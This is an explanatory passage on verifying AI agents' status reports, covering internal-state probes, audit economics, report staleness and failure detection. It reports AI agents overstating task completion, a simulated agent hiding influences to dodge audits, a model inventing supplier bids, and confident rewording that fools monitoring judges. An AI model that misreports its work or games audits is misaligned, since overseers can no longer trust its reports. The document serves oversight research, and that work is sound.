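Xu and colleagues' own system, MCAIR, ignores the wording of the report. A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and these may contain signs that a report is about to overstate the work. MCAIR reads them with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on such numbers. For each run it joins three lists into one:

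z = [first step; weighted average of the last few steps before the report; reporting step]

risk = σ(w · z + b)

The first step contains the original task, and later steps contain what the agent has encountered since. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers collected 3,210 runs by three small open models, and 940 of the runs ended in an overstated report. On held-out runs, the probe's AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.934, higher than that of any judge they tried. The probe can also score every step, and the average score for runs that ended in an overstated report was already elevated while the agent was still working.

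When the risk passes 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to review its own history for failed tools, unsupported progress and undisclosed substitutes. It prompts the same review again before the agent delivers its report. The table shows the share of reports that overstated completion.

| Agent's model and instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
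| Gemma 3 12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

An instruction to be honest costs nothing and achieved a good part of the improvement by itself. The two measures together did best.

MCAIR has two practical limits. First, the principal needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally provide. Second, every overstated report in the collection came from a task with a broken tool or an unavailable source, so the study does not test whether the probe would catch an agent that uploads good work to the wrong place and sincerely reports it as delivered.

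### Screening a thousand reports

A classifier that is too inaccurate to settle whether a report is true may still help decide which reports to check first. Advani's customer-service data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so about 70 in every 1,000 completion reports were false. The table applies the accuracy he measured for one of his classifiers to 1,000 such reports.

| Reports flagged | False reports caught | False alarms | False reports left | Share of unflagged reports that are false |
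|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 | 1.0% |

In the row for 100 flagged reports, the classifier catches about 50 of the 70 false successes, based on the 72% it caught at that flagging rate. The other 50 flags are false alarms. That leaves 20 false reports among the 900 unflagged ones, or 2.2%. If the principal had picked 100 reports at random, it would have caught about seven.

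Flagging more reports brings diminishing returns. The first 50 flags catch 36 false reports, the next 50 catch 14, and the next 100 catch 12. Too many alarms also make the important ones harder to find. More than 100 went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

These figures are uncertain. Advani's 95% interval for the 72% runs from 63% to 80%, so between 1.6% and 2.9% of the unflagged reports would be false. The classifier would do worse in an unfamiliar domain, and the starting figure of 7% would rise if the delegate moved to harder tasks.

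Advani also reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. That figure is not comparable with the classifier's 72%, because his precision and recall figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The AUROC scores are the fairer comparison, and they still favour the classifier.

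A flag is a reason to make a state check. About one in 45 unflagged reports would still be false, so the principal should not treat a missing flag as verification and should leave the report's verification field at "unchecked".

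## Deciding when a check is worth its cost

At 2:20 the coordinating agent has a report that the migration is complete. It can switch customers over now, or spend $100 comparing the databases first. Assume for now that the comparison is always accurate. The check prevents a $20,000 loss if the report is false. Otherwise, the agent spends $100 and then switches customers over anyway.

### The break-even rate

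Let *p* be the false-completion rate for reports of this kind, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *c* the cost of a check. Acting without a check loses *pL* on average, so a check is worth its cost when:

*pL* > *c*

The break-even rate is therefore *c*/*L*. For the migration, it is $100/$20,000 = 0.5%, or one false report in 200. The table applies the rule to three of the rates calculated earlier from Advani's data.

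| Reports | False-completion rate | Expected loss without a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 11% | $2,200 | Check |
| Left unflagged by the text classifier | 2.2% | $440 | Check |
| Telecom tasks | 0.4% | About $80 | Don't check |

The last decision is sensitive to the telecom rate, which could be as high as 2.5% once the unclassified runs are counted. If the rate is 0.4%, an unnecessary check wastes about $20, but if it is 2.5%, skipping the check loses $400 more on average than making it. A principal that can't tell which rate applies should therefore check.

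*L* should include only losses that the check would prevent. If the migration has failed, somebody must redo it whether or not the coordinating agent finds out before the switch, so the work of redoing it doesn't count.

*L* also depends on the decision. If wrongly marking the job as done costs $50 to fix, a $100 check is never worth it. If wrongly deleting the old database costs $1 million, the break-even rate for the same check is 0.01%, and no delegate described so far has a rate that low.

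The rule also covers reports of failure. If the subagent reports "migration failed", the coordinating agent can wake the engineer for $500 or check first for $100. Checking first saves money on average only if more than 20% of such reports are false. A report of "impossible" usually deserves more suspicion, because the principal may respond by giving up something valuable. Jason Lemkin risked little by trying the rollback that Replit's agent had called impossible, and it could restore his whole database.

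Screening helps when the break-even rate falls between the false-report rates for flagged and unflagged reports. For the 1,000 completion reports in the screening example, 70 of them false, the next table adds the cost of checking the flagged reports to the losses from false reports that go undetected.

| Reports flagged and checked | Total cost if a false report loses $2,000 | Total cost if it loses $20,000 |
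|---|---|---|
| None | $140,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 50 | $73,000 | $685,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $410,000 |
| 200 | $36,000 | $180,000 |
| All 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With $2,000 at stake, the break-even rate is 5%. After the classifier flags 200 reports, only 1% of the rest are false, so checking them would waste money. With $20,000 at stake, the break-even rate drops to 0.5%, so the principal should check every report.

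### Allowing for errors and delay

Real checks miss some false reports, reject some true ones and take time. Let *d* be the share of false reports that the check catches, *a* the share of true reports that it wrongly rejects, *K* the cost of each false alarm, and *D* the cost of the delay. The check is now worth making when:

*pdL* > *c* + *D* + (1 − *p*)*aK*

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The right side is what it costs, including the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the new break-even rate:

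(*c* + *D* + *aK*) / (*dL* + *aK*)

Suppose the comparison catches 80% of false reports and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and each false alarm costs $500 because it wakes the engineer. Ordering pauses while the comparison runs, which loses $200 in sales. The break-even rate then rises from 0.5% to 2.0%.

| False-completion rate | Loss prevented | Cost of checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
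| 11% | $1,760 | $322 | Gains $1,438 |
| 2.2% | $352 | $324 | Gains $28 |
| 0.4% | $64 | $325 | Loses $261 |

At 2.2%, running the check is about as good as skipping it, although it was clearly worthwhile when the check was perfect. Most of the change comes from the delay, so a principal in this position would gain more from a faster comparison than from a more accurate one.

If 11% of reports are false to begin with, about 2.5% of those that pass this comparison are still false, for an expected loss of about $500. A second check could therefore be worth making, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses the standard formula for combining independent checks. If two independent checks each catch 80% of false reports, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they catch 96%. Running the same comparison program twice would catch far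 fewer, because it will probably miss the same errors both times.

Some checks are much more reliable when they flag a problem than when they find none. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 inspect 46 runs for cheating. They reviewed the results by hand and found cheating in every run GPT-5 had flagged as suspicious, but they warn that it may have missed other cases. A principal should act on a flag from such an inspector but treat a pass as only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

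A check's accuracy can also depend on the agent's writing style. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to sound confident, which changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A database comparison doesn't use the message, so its wording cannot affect the result.

### Random audits and the inspection game

So far *p* has been fixed, but a delegate that gains from false reports may make more of them if it learns that nobody checks. Economists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect.

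Suppose an outside contractor runs the subagent and earns a $300 bonus for each migration it reports as complete. If an audit shows that the report was false, the contractor forfeits the bonus and pays a $900 penalty. An honest report of a failed migration earns no bonus.

Let *g* be the gain from an undetected false report and *F* the loss when caught. If the principal audits a share *q* of reports, a false report earns (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* on average. This is zero when:

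*q* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

The break-even audit rate here is 300/1,200, or 25%. At an audit rate of 10%, a false report earns the contractor $180 on average, and at 40% it costs the contractor $180. Any rate above 25% removes the incentive to misreport, so the principal can audit slightly more than a quarter of the reports instead of all of them. The principal should choose the sample at random after the reports arrive, because a contractor that can predict the audits can misreport the jobs that won't be audited.

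Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mention a real penalty of this kind in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a driver caught evading a $5 toll owes $105, so catching 5/105 of evaders, just under 5%, makes evasion unprofitable.

If an audit catches only some of the false reports it examines, the principal must audit more often. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) states the condition in terms of the overall chance of detection, so if audits catch 80% of false reports, the required audit rate rises from 25% to 31%. The paper also includes a term for the effort each kind of report takes. Less auditing should be needed when fabricating a false report is harder than writing an honest one, although the printed condition has the sign of the effort term reversed.

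Audits at this rate deter deliberate misreporting but do little about mistakes. If 11% of the contractor's completion reports are false by accident, auditing 25 out of 100 leaves about eight false ones among the other 75, and those cost about $165,000 in total. Random audits are most useful where the break-even rule alone would lead to no checks, because they keep a low false-completion rate from rising.

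The principal also has to keep auditing after the audits stop finding anything. If every report is honest, each audit wastes $100, and the principal is tempted to stop. Once it stops, the agent can gain from misreporting again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the equilibrium of a game between an AI "solver" and an AI "auditor". For the migration, with no false alarms, its formulas give an audit rate of 25% and a false-report rate of 0.5%. The false-report rate equals the break-even rate because only at that rate does the principal do equally well whether or not it audits.

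A heavier penalty therefore doesn't reduce false reports in this game. Tripling the penalty to $2,700 cuts the audit rate to 10%, but the false-report rate stays at 0.5%. Cutting the cost of an audit to $20 lowers that rate to 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two sides may keep drifting around this balance instead of settling at it.

The principal can escape the cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance and using a random number generator to decide when to audit, even if recent audits have found no problems. Das and colleagues assume such a commitment, and in their model a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the principal worse off. They also find that, under certain assumptions, adjusting audit rates to the mix of incoming reports is no better than fixing them beforehand.

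### Which reports to audit

A delegate seldom gains from every kind of false report. The economist Robert Townsend built his 1979 theory of costly state verification on this idea. In his basic case, a borrower knows what its business earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. The borrower would like to claim poor earnings and repay less. The efficient contract sets a fixed repayment and has the lender inspect only when the borrower reports that it can't pay. A borrower that pays in full has nothing to gain by exaggerating its earnings, so the lender has no reason to check.

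Das and colleagues build on this work and cover cases with many possible reports. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. An applicant could gain by understating their assets, but not by overstating them. In their model, the auditor doesn't check reports that would bring too little benefit to be worth faking. If the penalty for a false report is always the same, the auditor checks reports more often when they would bring a larger benefit.

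Suppose the contractor's $300 bonus for "complete" stays in place, "blocked" brings an extra $120 of computing budget, and "failed" brings nothing. The penalty for any false report is $900 plus the loss of the gain. The audit rates below remove the incentive to misreport a failed migration.

| Report | Gain over an honest "failed" | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $300 | 25% |
| Blocked | $120 | 12% |
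| Failed | $0 | 0% |

The principal should find out what the delegate gains from reporting each status before deciding which ones to audit. If the delegate is rewarded only for finishing, the principal should audit reports of "done". If the delegate also gets more staff, money or time whenever it is stuck, the principal should audit reports of "blocked" as well.

These audit rates again cover only deliberate misreporting. The robot agent that blamed a jammed drawer had no budget to win. Under the break-even rule, a "failed" or "blocked" report may need a check even when no reward is attached to it.

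Using agents' own reports to decide who gets checked can also backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reports in which a model rates how much each part of a question influenced its answer. The auditor tests a rating by altering that part of the question a few times and seeing whether the answer changes. So few trials give a noisy result, so even an accurate rating usually loses some points.

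If the auditor mostly tests the parts that the model rated as important, the model can avoid losses by rating everything at zero. Under this rule, a simulated agent that maximised its score hid 36.9% of the influences by rating them at zero. When the auditor chose what to test without regard to the ratings, the agent reported all the influences truthfully. Choosing 10% of the audits this way was enough to raise truthful reporting to about 98%.

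Townsend's borrower can avoid inspection only by handing over the full repayment. The danger arises when a delegate can avoid a check without giving anything up. If the coordinating agent checks only the rows marked "passed", and its checks sometimes reject good work, the subagent does better by marking everything "may need confirmation". The remedy from Zhang and colleagues is easy to apply to status reports, although they did not study them. The principal can direct most of its checks at the reports that earn the delegate a reward and choose the rest at random from all reports.

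### Whether AI delegates respond to incentives

These models assume that the delegate weighs a gain against a loss, but many of the false reports described earlier look more like mistakes. The agent that reported "All clean" had filtered out any error messages before it read the output, and a penalty would not have restored them. A penalty can make a careful worker check again only if the worker suspects a second look is needed.

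An AI agent may also lose nothing if it is caught making a false report. A subagent that stops existing when its task ends has no wages to forfeit and won't remember being caught. If the penalty *F* is zero, the audit rate needed to remove the incentive to misreport, *g*/(*g* + *F*), equals 1, which means auditing every report.

Su makes a similar argument about effort. Suppose a delegate nets $100 from a job it skimps on and $80 from one it does properly, but loses all future work if it skimps. In Su's model, it will do the job properly only if it values the next job at 20% or more of the present one. An agent whose identity and memory end with the job places no value on the next one, so the threat of losing future work doesn't deter it from skimping.

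The usual reply is that training can supply the missing loss. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely, whether or not the model cares about the penalty or remembers it. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense. A penalty in training can therefore stand in for *F*, but it affects later versions of the model, and the principal may not control the training.

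Their experiment gives this reply some support. They trained two copies of a small coding model together, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either let the program through or tried to write a test that would expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards and penalties and could switch after each of 80 training rounds.

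| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The changing rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best fixed set, and by 32% on a separate collection of coding problems compared with the simple fixed rewards. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. On the separate collection, it also completed fewer tasks than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards. Another version trained the solver alone and rewarded it for declining, and it declined almost everything. A principal that rewards "blocked" reports too generously could get the same result.

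This is limited evidence about status reports because each method had a single training run and the researchers counted incorrect programs, which a solver could submit in good faith. The fixed penalties barely helped, so a penalty alone was not enough. OpenAI's confession training, which rewarded honesty directly, also had only a modest effect.

Models can also respond to incentives without further training if they are told the consequences. Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports. When the expected payoff was printed beside each option, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever had the highest payoff, whether that was suppression or the truth. When they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often.

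Vague encouragement appears to do less. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, Su found that adding incentive language to the instructions had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62, where *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect). Giving the agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. In these runs, Su measured whether the agents succeeded, not whether they reported truthfully. Su's results on false claims come from a simulation with the agents' response to incentives built in.

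Losing future assignments can also serve as *F*, at least for whoever runs the agent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a damaged reputation would reduce an agent's future earnings. They also propose that the delegate post a bond before starting work. The principal can dispute the result within a set period by posting a matching bond, and the delegate loses its bond if a panel rules against it. The company behind the agent bears that loss and can respond by changing the model, the instructions or its own checks. In *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), the penalty is restricted access after a noisy audit of a block of tasks. A longer block gives the principal more chances to notice misconduct, but the penalty arrives later and so deters less. Neither paper includes a test on real agents' status reports.

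Until such tests exist, a principal should treat deterrence as a possible bonus. The principal can use the break-even rule to decide which checks to run, since it works the same way for lies and mistakes, and then add random audits.

### Learning from past checks

Every check the principal makes is also evidence about the delegate's next report. A simple way to use it is to start from a typical rate and treat that rate as if it came from earlier checks. One false report in nine is about 11%, so the estimate becomes:

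(false reports found + 1) / (reports checked + 9)

A principal with more confidence in the starting rate can use larger numbers in the same proportion, which makes the estimate change more slowly.

| Reports checked | False reports found | Estimated rate | Expected loss on the next migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1% | $2,222 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.7% | $339 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.4% | $678 |
| 191 | 0 | 0.5% | $100 |

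The subagent needs 191 clean checks in a row to reach the break-even rate. Those checks would cost $19,100, nearly as much as one bad switch, so the coordinating agent will probably never have grounds to stop checking migrations. If a false report cost only $2,000, the break-even rate would be 5%, and 11 clean checks would be enough.

The principal should estimate the rate of false reports by checking a random sample. In the screening example, half of the 100 flagged reports were false, compared with 7% of all reports, so a principal that looked only at flagged reports would overestimate the rate about sevenfold. The principal shouldn't count unchecked reports as correct, and if the check catches only 80% of false reports, it should divide the rate it finds by 0.8. It should also give old results less weight when the model, its instructions or its tools change, since the delegate may no longer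 behave as it did.

A principal that reviews the record after every job will eventually see a bad run by chance and may drop a good delegate because of it. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes an audit that avoids this by keeping a running score. Suppose the contract allows 2% of reports to be false. The score starts at 1, and each true report multiplies it by 0.9 and each false one by 5.9. With these multipliers, the score stays the same on average if exactly 2% of reports are false. The principal withholds payment if the score passes 20. A delegate that stays within the 2% allowance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever losing payment this way, however often the principal checks. Two false reports in the first seven checks are enough to push the score past 20.

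A long clean record can still mislead if the delegate earned it on easy work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A principal who starts a new delegate on small jobs can inflate its record in the same way without anyone intending it.

A "done" report can be more likely to be false on a hard task than on an easy one, even when the agent admits a larger share of its failures on hard tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents reported 88.2% of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. But harder tasks also produce more failures. If an agent completes 95% of its easy tasks and half of its hard ones, then at those rates about 4% of its "done" reports on easy tasks would be false, compared with about 41% on hard tasks.

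The principal should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of credentials, each for a particular skill and signed by a principal that verified the work. After two hundred correct reports about renamed files, the principal would check the subagent's file renames less often, but would check its migrations as often as before.

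The size of the reward matters as well as the difficulty. A contractor that reports honestly when a false report would gain it $300 may not when it would gain $3,000. If the penalty stays at $900, the audit rate needed to remove the incentive rises from 25% to 77%. Tomašev and colleagues propose capping the value of the transactions that a low-trust agent can handle. Such a cap also limits what a delegate can gain by building a good record on small jobs and then misreporting a large one.

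## Reports that have aged and delegates that have gone silent

A report that was true at 2:15 can be false by 2:35 because a customer placed an order in between. The break-even calculations so far don't account for reports that become false after they arrive.

A claim about a past event can't go out of date, but a claim about a current state can. If "I copied 212 tables at 1:05" was ever true, it stays true. "The new server holds every row" can become false if customers, scheduled jobs, other agents or the subagent itself change the data. Reports of trouble go out of date too. "Blocked, waiting for permission" becomes false when someone grants the permission, and a principal that acts on the old message may wake an engineer unnecessarily.

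### Average report age

*The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age of a status update as Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*), where *t* is the current time and *u*(*t*) is the timestamp of the latest update received. This equals the report age if the timestamp records when the delegate looked.

Suppose a delegate observes the state every *T* minutes and each report takes *D* minutes to arrive. A report is already *D* minutes old on arrival. Its age then rises steadily to *D* + *T*, when the next one replaces it. The average is halfway between:

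average report age = *D* + *T*/2

If the subagent checks every 30 minutes and its reports take 5 minutes to arrive, the coordinating agent's information is between 5 and 35 minutes old, and 20 minutes old on average. Cutting the delivery time to 1 minute would reduce the average to 16 minutes. Keeping the 5-minute delivery time but checking every 10 minutes would reduce it to 10, so more frequent checks can help more than faster delivery.

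Irregular reporting raises the average age of a principal's information, because the principal is more likely to need it during a long gap between reports than a short one. Gaps that alternate between 10 and 50 minutes still average 30, but the average age rises from 20 minutes to about 27.

### The chance that an old report still holds

Suppose a state changes at a constant rate λ and does not change back. Divide the report's age *t* into *n* short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches:

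probability that a report of age *t* still holds = e^(−λ*t*)

If a state lasts eight hours on average, λ is 1/8 per hour. A two-hour-old report of that state is still true with probability e^(−2/8), or 0.78. The table applies the formula to the $20,000 switch, assuming the report was true when the delegate observed the state.

| Report age | Probability that it still holds | Expected loss from acting on it |
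|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 0.995 | $100 |
| 30 minutes | 0.94 | $1,200 |
| 2 hours | 0.78 | $4,400 |
| 8 hours | 0.37 | $12,600 |

After 2.4 minutes, the expected loss equals the $100 cost of a new check. With *c* as the cost of the check and *L* as the loss, the general formula for this break-even age is:

−ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / λ

If acting on a false report cost only $2,000, the report could be relied on for about 25 minutes. Both time limits are too long when the report may have been false from the start. If 11% of such reports are false when made, and a true one has a 78% chance of still being true two hours later, a two-hour-old report is true with probability 0.89 × 0.78, or 69%.

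The principal can estimate λ from the system's log. Six changes in 48 hours suggest an average of eight hours between changes, though with so few changes the true rate could easily be higher. The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment. If a clean-up job runs at 3:00 every night, a report from 2:55 may be useless ten minutes later.

Some states do change back. If a server switches between busy and idle at the same rate λ in each direction, the probability that a report of age *t* matches the present state is (1 + e^(−2λ*t*))/2. For the eight-hour state, that probability is 0.80 after two hours and approaches 0.5, no better than a coin toss, as the report gets older.

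### Age and error

An old report can be correct. A six-hour-old report that the office is closed for the holiday probably needs no update, and paying for one would be a waste. To separate harmless age from error, Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, introduced a measure that grows only while the receiver is wrong. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) writes it in this form:

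Ω = δ × (*t* − *S*)

Here δ is 1 if the receiver's information is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *S* is the time it last became wrong. Suppose the subagent finds at 1:40 that all tables match, and a customer's order at 1:55 makes that false. At 2:10 the coordinating agent checks the tables itself and sees that the order is missing.

| Time | What the coordinating agent has | Report age | Age of incorrect information |
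|---|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | A correct report | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 2:05 | A report that has been false since 1:55 | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2:10 | A new reading | 0 | 0 |

In the setting that Maatouk and colleagues studied, sending updates constantly minimised the average age, the average error and the new measure. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly when updates take up time or other resources, as they do when a delegate has to stop work to check and the principal has to stop to read the report.

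A principal can't use the age of incorrect information to decide whether to trust a report, because it would already have to know that the report was wrong. But it can calculate the measure afterwards from the execution record and use it to choose a better reporting schedule.

*The Age of Gossip in Networks* (Yates, 2021) measures age in state changes instead of minutes. A report has a version age of three if the state has changed three times since the observation. If a system numbers its changes, a principal can find the version age by subtracting the latest change number at the time of the observation from the current one.

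### Herding on old load data

When many principals act on the same old report, their decisions can make it false. *How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) models jobs arriving at a group of servers. Jobs take one second on average to process, and a shared board listing the length of each server's queue updates only every *T* seconds. The paper compares three ways for a job to choose a server: picking one at random, taking the one with the shortest listed queue, or picking two or three at random and joining the one among them with the shortest listed queue.

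Joining the shortest queue worked best when the information was current. But in simulations with 100 servers, it became worse than choosing a server at random even at very small values of *T*, especially when the servers were busy. At 90% of capacity, a job sent to a random server spends ten seconds in the system on average, so jobs that used the board to pick the shortest queue averaged more than ten seconds.

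Mitzenmacher calls the cause "herd behavior". Every job that arrives between two updates goes to the few servers listed as idle, which soon have the longest queues while others stand empty. He compares it to a supermarket announcing that a new checkout is open. TranSend, an early web system, had the same problem, and its developers saw queue lengths swing rapidly.

Choosing the better of two random servers worked best over a wide range of update intervals. It worked better than choosing the best of three because comparing more servers sends more jobs to the same ones. Once the information was old enough, choosing a server purely at random worked better.

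The damage depended on how the information's age varied as well as on its average age. When Mitzenmacher gave each job information of a randomly varying age, every strategy that used the information did much better than when all of it was equally old, even though the average age was the same. Jobs that arrived together saw different queue lengths and so spread out, and some happened to get nearly current data.

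AI agents can herd in the same way if several coordinating agents share a list of idle subagents. Suppose the list updates every ten minutes and shows one idle subagent. If ten coordinating agents each have a job to assign before the next update, that subagent could get all ten. One remedy in Mitzenmacher's paper is for each job to add itself to the board as soon as it picks a server. TranSend's developers used essentially this method. When updates were infrequent, it did better in his simulations than choosing between two servers. A coordinating agent should likewise mark a subagent as taken on the shared list when it assigns the job.

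Better networks have not removed the problem. *Balanced allocation* (2026), a study of large online services, notes that software distributing requests across the world cannot have perfect information about every server, and that the information it has may be out of date.

### Shop records that nobody has counted

A record can look fresh even when nobody has checked the thing it describes in months. A shop's computer usually calculates its stock by adding deliveries and subtracting sales. The last sale may have updated the total a minute ago, but theft, breakage and scanning mistakes don't appear in it until someone counts the items on the shelf.

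DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops belonging to one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. That figure doesn't show how large the errors were, and another retailer's records might be better or worse.

If the record is too low, the shop buys stock it already has, and if it shows five items when the shelf is empty, the shop doesn't reorder. The second error can persist because the missing items can't sell, and without a sale the record stays at five.

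DeHoratius and Raman found that stock audits were among the practices that reduced inaccuracy. They also found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in inaccuracy, compared with 2.7% for differences between shops. A retailer like this one would therefore gain more from choosing which products to count than from looking for the worst shop.

### Agents that treated expected stock as delivered

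In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and sent a subagent to fill the machine. After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation with an expected arrival date, then a second email when the goods were available.

Many runs went wrong between those two emails. On the morning of the expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. It told the subagent to stock the machine, and the subagent reported an error because there was nothing to stock. The agent could have waited for the second email or checked again that afternoon, but it often tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent declared the business closed after failing to stock the machine,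 then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

A confirmation with an expected date is a forecast. It has no report age, because nobody has yet observed the goods arriving.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and correctly found nothing. It kept relying on that check after the goods came, emailing the supplier every day with growing threats and eventually demanding $30,926.50. An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It then tried again and made some sales.

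Backlund and Petersson found little sign that full memory caused these breakdowns. Across models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day the agent's memory filled up. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

These were early 2025 models, and newer ones earn much more. Andon Labs, which made the test, has since released a version that covers a full simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says this version adds delayed and failed deliveries and that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but it describes models competing with one another, so the human estimate may not be directly comparable. Opus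 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, so its balance is weak evidence of how carefully it tracked deliveries.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that gives agents 20 machines, a shared warehouse and a three-day wait for every order. Four of the five models tested earned less than a simple rule-based program. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so current models still have trouble managing stock over time. But the test can't show whether they would repeat the 2025 mistake, because goods due on a given day arrive before the agent starts work and its daily report lists stock in transit separately.

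### Timeouts

Suppose the subagent starts copying at 1:05 and the coordinating agent has heard nothing by 1:45. The subagent may still be copying a large table, it may have crashed, or it may have finished and sent a report that got lost.

The longer a delegate stays silent, the more likely it is to have crashed, but silence alone can't prove it. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) considers systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of work can take, where a crashed process looks the same as one that is only "very slow". Any timeout is therefore a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting real crashes.

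For example, suppose a working subagent takes ten minutes on average to report, with times that follow the same exponential curve as before. Suppose also that 2% of subagents crash before reporting, each crash costs $10 for every minute it goes unnoticed, and a false alarm costs $500 because it wakes the engineer. With a timeout of τ minutes, the average cost per job is:

0.98 × $500 × e^(−τ/10) + 0.02 × $10 × τ

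| Timeout | Working subagents wrongly suspected | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | $180 | $2 | $182 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | $24 | $6 | $30 |
| 60 minutes | 0.25% | $1 | $12 | $13 |
| 120 minutes | Almost none | $0 | $24 | $24 |

The cheapest timeout is about 55 minutes, more than five times the average reporting time. If the coordinating agent responds to silence with a $100 state check instead of waking the engineer, the best timeout falls to about 39 minutes because the check costs less.

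Real reporting times often include a few very long waits that would be almost impossible under this curve. So a principal should base the timeout on the delegate's own past reporting times for the same kind of job.

### Heartbeats and failure detectors

A delegate can make its silence more informative by sending a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals to show that it is still running. This is especially useful when the delegate reports only changes, because silence could otherwise mean either that nothing has changed or that the delegate is no longer running.

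A failure detector is a program that lists which processes it suspects have crashed. Chandra and Toueg outline one based on heartbeats. With invented times, it would work like this in the migration:

1. The subagent sends "alive" every minute.
2. If the coordinating agent hears nothing for three minutes, it lists the subagent as suspected.
3. If another "alive" arrives, it removes the subagent from the list and extends the limit to five minutes.

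The detector adapts to a slow delegate by extending the time limit after each false alarm. In many practical systems the false alarms eventually stop, although Chandra and Toueg point out that this isn't guaranteed if delays have no upper bound.

A failure detector is judged by its completeness, meaning that it eventually suspects every crashed process, and its accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or avoid false alarms by suspecting none.

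Chandra and Toueg show that even a detector that makes mistakes indefinitely can be useful, as long as the system around it tolerates them. In their algorithms, a run of false suspicions may stop processes from reaching a decision, but it never makes them reach conflicting ones. A principal can follow the same rule by limiting what it does on suspicion alone. Reading the new database is safe whether or not the subagent is alive, but starting a second subagent on the same tables is unsafe because the first may still be writing to them. Isis, a system Chandra and Toueg mention, forced any suspected process to shut down, which made the suspicion true. The coordinating agent could similarly revoke the first subagent's access before starting the second.

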